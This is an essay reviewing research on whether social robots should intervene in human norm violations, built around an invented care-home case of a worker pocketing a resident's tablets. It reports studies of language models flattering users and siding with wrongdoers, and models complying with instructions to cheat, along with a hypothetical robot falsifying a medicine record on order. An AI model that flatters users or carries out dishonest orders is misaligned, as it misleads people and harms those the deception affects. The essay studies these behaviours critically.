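# Robots that intervene in human moral behaviour: the case, the required competence and the objections

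## What it means for a robot to predict moral behaviour or to intervene in it

Machine ethics is research on what moral capacities an artificially intelligent machine should have and how engineers could build them. Much of it deals with the machine's own conduct, such as whether a military robot may use lethal force, but a smaller line of work looks at how the people around the machine behave. A robot that helps on a hospital ward or in a home will sometimes be present when someone does something wrong, or be ordered to do something wrong itself. It could carry on with its task, refuse, ask a question, object or fetch somebody. Researchers in human–robot interaction study which response suits each situation and how people react to it.

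The robots in question are social robots. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, apply the term to any robot that collaborates with, looks after or helps people. Their definition depends on what the robot does, not how it looks, so a faceless robot that lifts patients out of bed qualifies.

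A norm is a community's shared standard for what people should, may or must not do in a given context. For example, a punch that is a crime in the street is legitimate in a boxing ring. Norms differ from habits, since a speed limit still binds drivers when most of them exceed it. A norm violation is an act, request or remark that breaks a norm that applies in its context. Asking a colleague to falsify a record, for example, is a violation even if the colleague declines.

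### Why predict people at all?

In *Teaching robots to behave ethically*, a 2015 essay for the robotics website Robohub, Malle argues that humans are harder to predict than other animals because they are creative and adaptable. Programmers therefore can't specify in advance the right response to everything a patient or pupil might do. The robot has to monitor how a person reacts to small changes and adjust as it goes.

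Yet people find one another fairly predictable, and Malle gives two reasons. People assume that others act on beliefs, desires and feelings, and they quickly infer what these are, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. They also know the norms of their community, which rule out most of what a person could physically do next. Suppose a nurse enters a room with a tray of medicine cups. An onlooker who can tell that she wants to finish her round, and who knows that each cup belongs to one named resident, can predict that she will check the name, hand over the cup, wait for the resident to swallow and sign the sheet. Without the norms, the onlooker would know only that she wants to finish her round. Malle concludes that a robot with both kinds of knowledge would predict people far better than one without.

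He adds that prediction is "not the end but the means to a more important end", namely interactions that are safe, effective and satisfying for the human. Parents will let a robot look after a toddler only if it can respond appropriately to what the toddler does, and prediction is useful because it helps the robot do so.

This is an argument from human psychology, and the essay reports no robot that became better at predicting people after learning their norms. The argument also stops short of intervention, because a response in Malle's sense may be as slight as fetching a blanket early, and a reprimand would satisfy few people. Malle goes further in *Integrating Robot Ethics and Machine Morality* (2016), where he describes regulating one another's behaviour as the socially most important function of morality. *We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, takes the same step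 for robots. It argues that following norms passively is not enough, because a robot will receive unethical commands and witness abuse or prejudice, and must respond competently.

A prediction is an estimate of what a person will do, or of how people will judge it, if the robot does not change its own behaviour. An intervention is anything a robot does to change a person's morally relevant behaviour.

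To predict behaviour, a robot can use a norm as evidence of what people tend to do, but to intervene, it needs the norm as a standard that their conduct should meet. In a home where staff steal medicine every week, a robot would be right to predict theft, even though the norm against theft would be as strong there as anywhere else. A robot that had learned only how people in that home usually behave would have no grounds for objecting to anything.

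### The care worker and the tablets

An invented case shows the difference. A robot in a care home carries trays, fetches things for residents and keeps the electronic record of the medicine round. One evening its camera picks up a care worker at a resident's bedside, tipping two painkillers out of her cup and putting them in his pocket. She does not react. On his way out, he tells the robot to record the dose as given.

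The robot has no direct evidence of why he did it. He may be stealing the tablets. The resident may also have refused them, and he may be returning them to the medicine room, or she may have asked him to keep them until after supper. The order to record the dose as given makes these innocent explanations less likely but does not rule them out, because a tired man at the end of a shift may just want to finish the paperwork.

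A robot that only predicts would use its camera images, its model of his aims and its knowledge of the home's norms to estimate that he will probably leave with the tablets, that the resident will probably be in pain by ten o'clock, and that the manager would probably judge the act to be wrong if she knew. The robot might use these estimates to plan its own evening, keeping out of his way at the door and scheduling an extra visit to the resident. The estimates do not affect what he does. But if the robot also obeys every order from staff, it will enter a false dose in the record and so become involved in the act, even though it was meant only to predict.

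A robot that intervenes has a range of responses open to it. They run, very roughly, from the mildest to the strongest.

| Response | What the care-home robot could do |
|---|---|
| Question | Ask the care worker what he is going to do with the tablets |
| Reminder | Mention that the resident's evening dose is due |
| Refusal | Decline to record the dose as given |
| Advice | Suggest that he put the tablets back, or note down why he removed them |
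| Rebuke | Tell him that taking a resident's medicine is wrong |
| Nudge | Show him the record with "not given" as the default entry, which he can change |
| Physical block | Stand in the doorway so that he cannot leave |
| Report to a third party | Tell the nurse in charge what its camera recorded |

The order is rough because an intervention can be strong in several ways. A block uses the most force in the moment, but a report, which uses none, may lead to the man losing his job. A nudge, which changes how a choice looks without removing any option, is gentler than a rebuke, but it can influence him without his noticing, which leaves him no chance to answer it.

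A robot can do harm even by asking a question. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments by Tom Williams and Ryan Blake Jackson, who both co-wrote the paper, in which a robot that asked for clarification of an improper request, instead of rejecting it outright, could have a bad influence on the person who made it and on bystanders. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. A plausible reason for the effect is that asking "which record do you mean?" suggests the robot is willing to falsify one. Asking the care worker why he has the tablets doesn't suggest any such willingness, so the finding is a stronger objection to some questions than to others.

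Reminders and advice leave the decision with the person, which is why Cappuccio, a researcher with a theory of "Virtuous Robotics", prefers them (University of New South Wales, 2020). He thinks robots are not always intelligent enough to make the best ethical choice for somebody, but they can remind, coach and encourage people, who remain responsible.

Refusal, or command rejection, is possible only when somebody has given the robot an order, and not every refusal is an intervention. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects ten examples of robots that do not do as a user asks. In one, a household robot does not fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty. In another, an assistant will not send phishing emails because doing so would be wrong. Only the refusal to send the emails is about the user's conduct. Slavkovik and her co-authors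 think that a machine's power to refuse is meaningless unless it can also give considered reasons. In the care home, the reason ("I did not see her take them") would probably matter more to the man than the refusal itself.

A rebuke tells a person that what they did or asked for was wrong. It always carries some face threat, linguists' term for the damage an utterance does to a person's self-image or freedom from imposition. Mott and colleagues therefore ask for proportionality, a match between the harshness of the response and the seriousness of the violation. Malle's Robohub essay opens with a hard case of physical blocking, in which a drunk car owner urgently needs to get her child to hospital. Malle leaves open whether her self-driving car should stop her from taking the wheel.

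### What a robot needs in order to respond well

Choosing among these responses takes more than a list of prohibitions. Malle and Scheutz use the term moral competence for the whole set of capacities that a person, or a robot, needs to deal adequately with moral situations. Their 2014 paper had four components, with norms and moral language as a single item. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), separate those two and arrive at five elements, which they order tentatively from prerequisites to the capacities that build on them:

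- A system of norms lets the robot work out what people should and should not do in the context at hand.
- A moral vocabulary gives it terms for norms ("fair"), for violations ("reckless") and for responses to violations ("forgive").
- Moral cognition and affect cover detecting and evaluating a violation, judging the person behind it, and whatever part emotion plays in that judgement.
- Moral decision making and action bring norms to bear on the robot's choice of what to do itself.
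- Moral communication is the capacity to express moral judgements to others and to explain the robot's own behaviour.

Malle and Scheutz's later handbook chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, keeps the same five elements but groups them differently. It classes norms and vocabulary as constituents, and judgement, action and communication as activities.

The predicting robot in the care home needs only a small part of this list. It must know the norms of the medicine round and have enough moral cognition to recognise that tablets in a pocket violate them. An intervening robot also needs to judge, act and usually speak. Malle and Scheutz are clear that detecting violations does not guarantee these other abilities. An agent that detects violations may still be unable to judge the violator, because blame depends on causes, intentions and what the person could have done instead. It may also fail to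 behave well itself, as young children spot many violations but still have trouble fitting the same norms into their own plans.

The list records what ordinary people expect of one another. Malle and Scheutz say that it does not determine what "true" moral competence is. Malle mentions in a 2016 article that soldiers are reluctant to report a comrade's violations because the unit expects loyalty. Care workers may expect the same of each other. A robot that met the night shift's expectations would record the dose and keep quiet, while the resident's family would expect something else. The framework identifies the capacities a robot needs to take part in moral life, but not whose expectations it should meet when they conflict.

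### Competence without agency

Philosophers had mostly asked instead whether a robot could be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. Malle and Scheutz set that question aside because, they say, the proposed tests for agency, such as embodiment, consciousness, a soul and free will, raise more conceptual questions than they answer. The concept of moral agency also combines the ability to decide, the mastery of norms and whatever makes blame appropriate. An engineer can build and test a robot's capacity to recognise theft without first settling whether a robot can be guilty of it.

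In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz borrows a more graded scheme from the philosopher James Moor. A coffee maker is an "ethical impact agent" because its coffee can please or scald people. A robot designed with precautions is an "implicit ethical agent", and it fails in situations its designers did not foresee. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat on top, and the cat jumps off and sprains an ankle. Scheutz wants robots to be "explicit ethical agents", which can identify ethical information in a situation and reach a reasonable decision even when principles conflict.

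Competence may be harder to separate from agency in practice than in theory. Malle and Scheutz themselves expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and a share of blame, once it appears to have a norm system and at least one of the other four elements. Families could therefore hold a robot responsible even if its manufacturer sold it as merely competent. Malle welcomes this in his 2016 article because he sees blame as a tool for changing behaviour, though he adds that it would work on a robot only if the robot could learn from it.

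If competence is a set of separate capacities, a robot can have some and lack others. It might judge but not decide, or do both but be unable to explain itself, and it might have any of these capacities to a degree, as children do. How much competence a robot needs depends on its job. Malle writes on Robohub that an elder-care robot can learn how to behave in a senior home and know little about how to act in a kindergarten, where it will never work. The role also determines the robot's duties. Briggs and colleagues describe a care-home robot that follows a resident to his room because he asks for help, although its job at that hour is to stay available in the common area. The request is harmless, but the robot makes a mistake by agreeing to it without knowing what its role requires.

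So the designers of the robot in the tablets case could aim for something modest. They could give it the norms of the medicine round and enable it to detect whether a tablet goes into a mouth or a pocket, ask a polite question and call the nurse in charge, who would decide whether the man is a thief.

Malle considers the narrow role a large advantage because it reduces the number of norms a robot must learn. Scheutz describes an elder-care case that gives reason for caution. A robot looks after one patient in one home. The patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication, which would be harmless, but the robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, and the connection is down. It can break the rule or let the patient suffer. Consulting the supervisor and relieving the patient's pain are both part of the robot's job, so a narrower role would not have removed the conflict.

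## Should a robot intervene at all?

A designer might hope to avoid such conflicts by building a robot that predicts what people will do, works around them and leaves their conduct alone. Researchers who want robots to intervene reply that this robot would influence people anyway. Much of their argument comes from Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. It has five steps:

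1. Robots that talk and work with people take part in social life, including its moral side.
2. People treat such robots as social and moral actors, whatever the robots really are.
3. What a robot says, and what it lets pass, changes how strictly the people around it apply their norms.
4. A robot that only predicts therefore still influences moral behaviour, in ways that nobody designed.
5. Designers should therefore make an appropriate response to norm violations one of their aims.

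Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and step 5 needs more support than its defenders usually give it.

### Do people treat robots as moral actors?

Robots take part in social life only where people put them. A welding arm in a cage takes no part, but Jackson and Williams expect talking robots to meet moral questions in elder care, childcare, military operations and mental health treatment. Even there, a person may be choosing the robot's words. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, reports that therapists who use robots with children operate them remotely, pressing a button for each line. The first step therefore describes a decision people make about robots, and some critics think they should decide differently.

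There is better evidence that people respond to machines socially. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the idea to work by Nass and colleagues, who found that people apply rules of politeness to computers even though they know computers have no feelings or motives. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, a study co-written by Brian Scassellati of Yale University, 80 people each played thirty rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot. Depending on the group, the robot cheated, cursed, insulted the player or stretched its hand. Players had strong emotional reactions to all three kinds of bad behaviour, but only cheating made them talk to the robot more.

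People can feel strongly about a robot's misconduct without behaving better in front of one, and some experiments suggest they behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 studies, in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, and an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, in which people cheated about three times as much with a machine as with another person. In the paper's own study, by contrast, participants became more cooperative when they delegated their choices to artificial agents. None of this work tested a robot on a ward, but it suggests that a robot at the bedside might restrain the care worker less than a colleague would.

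### An order to knock over a computer

The claim that robots change how people apply norms rests largely on experiments with ordinary dialogue software. When somebody asks for "the cup" and there are two cups, a talking robot needs to ask which one. In the systems that Jackson and Williams examined, the software asked this question as soon as it detected the ambiguity, before working out what the speaker wanted or whether the act was permissible.

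Jackson and Williams give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch Sean. The robot knows two Seans and asks which one to punch. It may have a moral reasoning component that would stop it from punching anybody, but it asks the question before that component has run, which implies that it is willing to punch one of them. Even if the robot later refuses to punch Sean Bailey, the person could still infer that it would punch the other Sean. Engineers can fix this fault by having the software check a request before asking about it.

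To find out whether such questions affect people, Jackson and Williams recruited 60 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 58 who passed an attention check. Participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not, for example, intentionally damage people's property. They then watched a fifteen-second video in which a person asks Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper gestures to one of two computers and answers that the experiment has been running all night. The scene was meant to show that the computers mattered.

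Participants then answered two questions on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible):

- Would the robot believe that it was morally permissible to knock over one of the computers?
- Would it be morally permissible for the robot to knock one over?

At this stage they thought not. The average answer was probably between 2.4 and 3.4 for the robot's supposed view, and between 1.8 and 2.6 for their own view.

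For the second video, which lasted ten seconds, the researchers randomly split participants into two groups of 29. One group saw the person ask Pepper to inspect the computer, and the other saw the person ask Pepper to knock it over. In both versions Pepper asked whether the person meant the left one or the right one. Everyone then answered the same two questions again. The "inspect" group controlled for the effects of hearing a clarifying question and of giving ratings twice.

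Ratings of permissibility rose more in the "knock over" group on both questions, by about one standard deviation. Psychologists regard a difference of that size as large, but with so few participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. Jackson and Williams report a Bayes factor of 331.1 for the question about the robot's view and 309.6 for the question about participants' own view. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, and researchers commonly call evidence above 100 decisive.

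Their earlier experiment, *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018), had produced even larger factors. Two tests of whether people misread the robot's intentions gave 1319 and 1099, and a test of whether they applied the norm less strictly gave 1069. Participants in the 2018 experiment read a dialogue and imagined themselves talking to a robot whose appearance was not described, while those in the 2019 study watched somebody else talk to a real robot. The "knock over" groups shifted by similar amounts in both studies, so a robot may influence bystanders as much as it influences the person giving the order.

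Large Bayes factors show that the groups differed, but not why. One group heard a person ask a robot to cause damage and the robot go along with it, while the other heard neither. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request alone, or repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer, could have raised the ratings. A third group, in which Pepper refused the same request or said nothing, would have helped separate these explanations.

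Some participants may also have learned something about the laboratory. If a colleague wants a computer knocked over and the robot doesn't object, they may conclude that this computer is scrap, while still thinking it wrong to destroy working equipment. Jackson and Williams raise this possibility themselves and suggest live experiments with interviews to find out what people infer.

A single rating straight after a ten-second video also can't show how long the change lasts or whether anybody would act on it. The safest reading is that when a robot seems willing to do damage, the damage looks more acceptable to people watching, at least for the moment. Pepper spoke in every version, so the experiment provides no evidence about robots that stay silent.

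### Flattering chatbots and obedient machines

Recent studies of software have larger samples and come closer to measuring behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter users too much. They put 11,587 queries to 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Of these queries, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers in 51% of cases on average.

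Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effect of such replies. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Endorsement made participants less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and by 10% in the live chat. Cheng and colleagues also analysed participants' letters to the other person, in which half the participants apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

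In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their judgement. So a robot might influence even people who don't see machines as moral actors.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the 28% may reflect the benefit of disapproval rather than the harm of flattery. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they found that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as endorsement. That finding is the most direct evidence here that letting something pass has an effect, but it is still quite indirect, because a chatbot that takes no side has still replied to somebody who wanted its opinion. Nobody has asked for the opinion of a robot carrying a tray past a bed, and the care worker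 may assume that it noticed nothing. Its silence would probably influence him more if he believed that it understood what it saw.

A robot that enters a false dose on request takes part in the deception rather than just staying silent about it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what happens when people can hand dishonest work to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, about half when they chose the examples used to train it, and about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

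Vague instructions seem to have caused much of the cheating. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked human agents and machines to cheat about equally often in the dice game. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they asked machines for slightly more cheating. By the same logic, a care worker who can tell a robot to "finish off the medicine round" never has to ask for a false entry, but if the robot asks him whether the resident took her tablets, he has to tell the truth or lie outright.

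The agents differed far more in whether they obeyed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that people complied with 42% of the instructions to cheat fully at dice, while the language model GPT-4 complied with 93%. In the tax game the figures were 26% and 61%. The people who refused could have earned more by complying. Subordinates who may refuse are a check on wrongdoing, which an employer loses by replacing them with obedient machines.

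Köbis and colleagues tested models that are no longer current, so the compliance rates they found may not hold for a robot built today. They tried several ways of making the models refuse, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. In a care home, the equivalent would be an explicit ban on recording a dose that the robot did not see the resident take.

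### From influence to intervention

If silent and obedient robots do affect how people behave, designers have a reason to think about what their robot leaves unchallenged and what it agrees to do. This does not by itself give them a reason to make it rebuke people.

In *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response*, Wen and Williams (2022) argue for this step only briefly. They say that robots have persuasive power over people and so can help to regulate behaviour by rejecting unethical commands and calling out violations. But rejecting a command and calling out a violation need separate defences. A robot that refuses an order takes no part in the act and, unlike Pepper, does not seem willing to. The experiments on clarifying questions and on delegation therefore support refusal at least as well as they support rebuke.

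They also support calling the nurse in charge, which shows that the robot has not ignored the matter and leaves any criticism to somebody with the standing to make it. Wen and Williams warn that a response whose harshness doesn't fit the violation can damage rapport and make communication less effective. A robot can refuse rudely too, but "I can't record that" is less likely to get the harshness wrong than a judgement of the man's character.

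When the care worker pocketed the tablets, nobody had yet given the robot an order it could refuse. A robot that only witnesses a violation can speak up, fetch somebody or carry on. Speaking up is fast, which matters because the resident may be in pain long before a report reaches the office. Everyone present also hears it, including the resident. The chatbot experiments give some support for speaking up, because people were more willing to make amends after a disapproving reply. But those people were taking part in a conversation about the conflict, and the care worker has not asked for the robot's view, so whether uninvited criticism works would have to be tested separately.

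The argument is also incomplete, because designers could give the robot less influence. A trolley that carries trays, has no voice and cannot open the medicine record will seldom seem to condone anything, and it could not obey an order to falsify a dose. Such a robot would suit a home that only needs its trays carried, but not a resident who wants company or help at night.

### Keeping robots out of such roles

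Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, would restrict robots much further. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she describes two responses to the moral limits of robots. Engineers can try to build "ethical" robots, or people can keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She sees some value in both but considers the second more responsible.

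Sharkey's case is partly technical, because the systems she surveyed worked only in narrow settings. One robot could stop other robots from entering a dangerous hole, and another could decide whether to remind a patient about medicine and whether to report a missed dose. A robot nanny would have to judge when to praise a child and when to restrain one, and a robot carer would face similar choices with older people. Sharkey thinks such choices require an understanding of people that robots lack. She also worries that if the humans in charge describe a machine as ethical or humane, they may forget that they remain responsible for what it does, and may let it make decisions it cannot make well.

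The technical part of Sharkey's argument is somewhat out of date. Language models will now discuss almost any quarrel that a user describes, so they have a much broader range than the robots of 2017. But the models that Cheng and colleagues tested had this breadth and still took the wrongdoer's side about half the time, so breadth alone evidently doesn't bring good judgement. Sharkey's point about responsibility does not depend on the state of the technology.

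van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, attack the idea that robots must have moral reasoning because they will inevitably play a larger part in people's lives. They examine the reasons that machine ethicists usually give, such as preventing harm and winning public trust, and find them inadequate. They call for a moratorium on selling artificial moral agents and leave it to supporters to find better reasons for building them.

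Supporters reply that, all things considered, there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. They argue that robots working among people will face moral situations, so it is better to prepare them. Sharkey's own example of a robot bartender, which might have to decide whom to stop serving, supports this reply. If pouring drinks takes moral competence, so do most jobs that bring a robot into contact with people, and her policy would leave few social robots in work. Sharkey could accept that, since she thinks robots can do plenty of good elsewhere, but a care home that already relies on a social robot would have to give it up or limit what it does.

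Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "artificial moral agent". van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the term for a robot that reasons morally, without real-time input from a human user, about matters beyond safety and security. In their reply to the critique, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) also include machines merely built to avoid unethical consequences. A robot with a fixed rule against recording unseen doses would count as a moral agent only in this wider sense. A robot that calls the nurse in charge is getting human input in real time. So a care home could probably respect the moratorium and still own a robot that refuses and calls for help, but it could not own one that concludes by itself that the man is a thief and tells him so.

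In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Sylvie Delacroix (2018) prefers systems that help people make moral decisions to autonomous moral agents. She fears that people who leave moral questions to machines will lose the ability to question their own practices. She also doubts that people could go on understanding an autonomous moral agent. Humans often revise their morals when something surprises them out of a deep bodily habit. Computers have no such habits, so she expects their moral outlook to change by a different process and drift away from ours.

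That is a speculative reason for rejecting autonomous agents, and it does not rule out intervention. Delacroix objects to machines that settle moral questions for people, but she wants decision-support systems to jolt people regularly out of their "moral torpor". A robot might do that by asking the care worker what he is going to do with the tablets, and he would still make the decision himself.

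In children's therapy, Mott recommends keeping a person in control of the robot throughout. She bases this on interviews with therapists who already use robots and on usability tests with novices. A child may unexpectedly ask about a painful subject, and a robot that answers badly, or mistakes fear for excitement, can leave the child feeling judged. She therefore treats remote operation as a goal in its own right, even though the novices found it confusing and slow to learn. A therapist is already in the session and can work the controls, but a care home would have to pay someone to do this at night, which removes much of the reason for having the robot.

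### What people wanted from the robot

In *Confrontation and Cultivation*, Mott and Williams (2023) asked 40 people recruited online what a robot should do when somebody breaks a norm. Participants imagined their first day as the "Robot Behavior Designer" for a team of three humans and three robots. They watched a video in which the robot Pepper asks a question about a project and a colleague called Lucas answers with a sexist remark. They chose the best and worst of several replies, including an apology, an attack and a reasoned objection. They then looked at storyboards in which robots responded too harshly or too mildly to other sexist remarks, and suggested improvements.

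Participants of different ages, sexes and occupations largely agreed that a good reply should teach the speaker something. An attack would end the conversation or provoke a quarrel, while an apology would move the blame from Lucas to the robot and suggest that he had been right. A few participants would allow a harsh reply if the speaker could not be taught or if other people needed defending.

Many of them were thinking of bystanders. One man wrote that an apology from the robot would tell the women on the team that the remark was acceptable. A woman said that sexist remarks obviously don't offend robots, but that the robots should stand up for everybody in the room. The effect on bystanders is a better reason for the robot to speak than any injury to the robot, and it applies in the care home too, where the resident may be listening.

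Participants disagreed about whether the robot should be the one to respond. Some thought everyone on a team should correct one another, while others left it to the people in charge. They also differed over how far a robot counts as a team member. One woman believed in shared responsibility and saw the robots as very humanlike, so she expected them to correct their colleagues. A man who believed equally firmly in shared responsibility saw them as equipment, and wrote that people who buy a robot would not want it "to challenge your thoughts and beliefs".

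Others opposed the robot's intervention for different reasons. A woman with leadership experience saw criticism as her own job and wanted robots to remind people that robots are not human. Another thought teams suffer when everybody is free to criticise, and said the robots should stick to the task.

The survey probably made intervention look more popular than it is. Participants read in the introduction that their job was to make sure the robots "respond appropriately" to conflicts, and the robot speaks in every reply that Mott and Williams describe. Participants apparently could not choose to have it stay quiet or fetch a manager. Some still objected to the robot's involvement. The study had only 40 participants and did not count opinions, so it can show what reasons people have but not how common each one is.

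Mott and Williams conclude that whether a robot should intervene depends on the setting. In a classroom, it may be best to leave rebukes to teachers, who know the children and can adapt with more empathy. In an airport, where strangers have few duties towards one another, a robot may need to respond itself. The care home is more like the classroom because its residents are vulnerable and its staff have defined duties, so calling the nurse in charge looks better than lecturing the man with the tablets. But on a night when he is the only member of staff on the floor, no colleague is there to criticise him if the robot doesn't. The robot's designer would need to know who normally corrects whom in that home, and whether the staff would accept correction from a robot.

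## Giving the robot norms

A robot needs many norms before it can object to anything, including, in a care home, a norm about who may correct whom. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count a standard as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too.

On a strict reading of this definition, a rule stops being a norm once too few people follow it. If most of the night staff pocketed tablets, the robot's grounds for objecting would depend on who it counted as part of the community.

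### What a norm system has to do

Norms depend heavily on place and occasion. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe an experiment in which 100 participants looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and typed what people may, must or must not do there. Of the actions participants most often said people are supposed to do, 95% came up for only one scene. A robot therefore can't use the same list of norms everywhere.

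The robot has to work out from cues which norms apply. Malle and Scheutz's 2015 paper lists the physical space, the time, people's roles, their relationships and what they are doing together. In the care home, if a man in uniform is at a bedside in the evening, holding a cup of tablets, the robot should apply the norms of the medicine round. If the same man tips tablets out of a cup in the medicine room during a stock count, he is probably doing his job. If the person at the bedside is the resident's daughter, the robot needs a different set of norms, because she has never promised to sign anything.

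A robot can get from cues to norms in two ways. It can collect cues until it is fairly sure what the occasion is, such as a medicine round, and then load all the norms for that occasion, or it can activate the norms linked to each object and person without identifying the occasion. Malle and colleagues don't know which method people use. In 2019 they thought machines could not yet recognise who is doing what to whom, and in which role, so they suggested limiting a robot to one setting and giving it a list of telltale signs, such as the medicine trolley in a care home.

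Norms also change, for example when a new manager starts requiring two signatures for painkillers. Sarathy (2019) argues in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty* that engineers can't simply hard-code norms, because norms shift as members enter and leave a society.

Norms also conflict. Malle and Scheutz describe three levels: concrete rules, broader principles and abstract values such as respect. Context affects which rule serves which value. Respect for a resident may mean knocking and waiting in the afternoon, but walking straight in when she has called for help.

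Malle and colleagues propose settling conflicts between norms by storing how strongly a community demands each one, on a scale where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Ordinary language offers clues to these values, since people largely agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" and "required" stronger than "suggested". When every available action breaks some norm, the robot chooses the action with the lowest total penalty. In an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz, the penalty is larger for stronger norms and grows the longer the violation lasts.

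When the patient wakes in pain while the connection to the supervisor is down, the robot can leave her in pain until morning, a long violation that grows more serious every hour, or give her a tablet without permission, a brief one. The algorithm would probably select the tablet, unless the designer had given the rule about permission a very large weight. The calculation makes the choice consistent, but somebody still has to set the weights.

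### Rules written by hand

The most direct way to give a robot norms is to write them as rules and have the robot check its plans against them. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes an example in which someone in a kitchen asks a robot for something to cut a tomato. Hand-written rules specify that a sharp-edged object will do and how to hold a knife. Before each step, the robot compares its next action with scenes stored in memory and goes ahead only if the closest match is acceptable.

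The robot plans to walk up behind a person with a knife. In the closest stored scene, somebody creeps up on a person and hits them with a baseball bat, so the robot changes its plan and calls out a warning first. Now the closest scene is a cook warning others while carrying a hot saucepan behind them, and the robot proceeds.

The method's main attraction is that an engineer can read every rule and every comparison. But the first comparison was close. The baseball bat scored 0.4465 for similarity, and a harmless scene in which somebody surprises a friend with flowers scored 0.4285. If the flowers had scored slightly higher than the bat, the robot would have approached with the knife and said nothing.

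The larger difficulty is the number of rules. Malle and Scheutz consider it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, and checking each possible action against a very large set of norms would also take too long. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot instead compare a new goal with the short list of things it is supposed to do in that context. If it finds no match, it says something like "This goal is not among my duties". The robot would then reject an order to wash the manager's car. It might well accept the order to record the dose as given, because keeping the record is one of its duties, so it would still need the explicit ban on recording unseen doses.

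Language models may reduce the labour of giving a robot norms. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates laboratory safety rules and manuals from ordinary language into conditions that software can check while a robot works. It expands 203 rules into 812 annotated examples. Care homes have written procedures too, and "sign after the resident has swallowed" looks like a good candidate for translation, though "treat residents with dignity" does not.

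### Learning from people

People learn most norms without reading them, and Malle and colleagues sort the evidence they use into four kinds:

- **Instruction:** a sign or a colleague states the norm.
- **Behaviour:** everybody does the same thing in much the same way.
- **Consequences:** people do something that costs them effort and benefits somebody else.
- **Approval and disapproval:** somebody frowns, complains or, more rarely, gives praise.

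On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. A robot that only counted how many people did each would treat the two behaviours alike. But people queue more uniformly than they eat ice cream, and everyone in line would rather be served at once, so queuing is probably a norm, while eating ice cream is just something people want to do.

Watching people is a poor way for a robot to learn prohibitions, because there is nothing to see when people obey them. The robot would learn less about what to object to in a well-run home, where it might never see anyone pocket a tablet or get told off for it.

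Learning algorithms have further problems. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes people and the rewards they receive, and infers what they value. Malle and colleagues write that, without additions, this method can't distinguish acts that benefit the individual from acts that benefit the community, or one role's norms from another's. In a classroom, such a machine would infer that the teacher is breaking the rules. In a care home, it might object when the nurse opens the drug cabinet, because nobody else does. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which nobody should let a robot practise on care-home residents.

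Most of these methods also teach a robot how to act without giving it a norm it could state. That may be enough for a robot that only has to behave well itself, but one that objects to what the care worker is doing has to be able to tell him which rule he is breaking.

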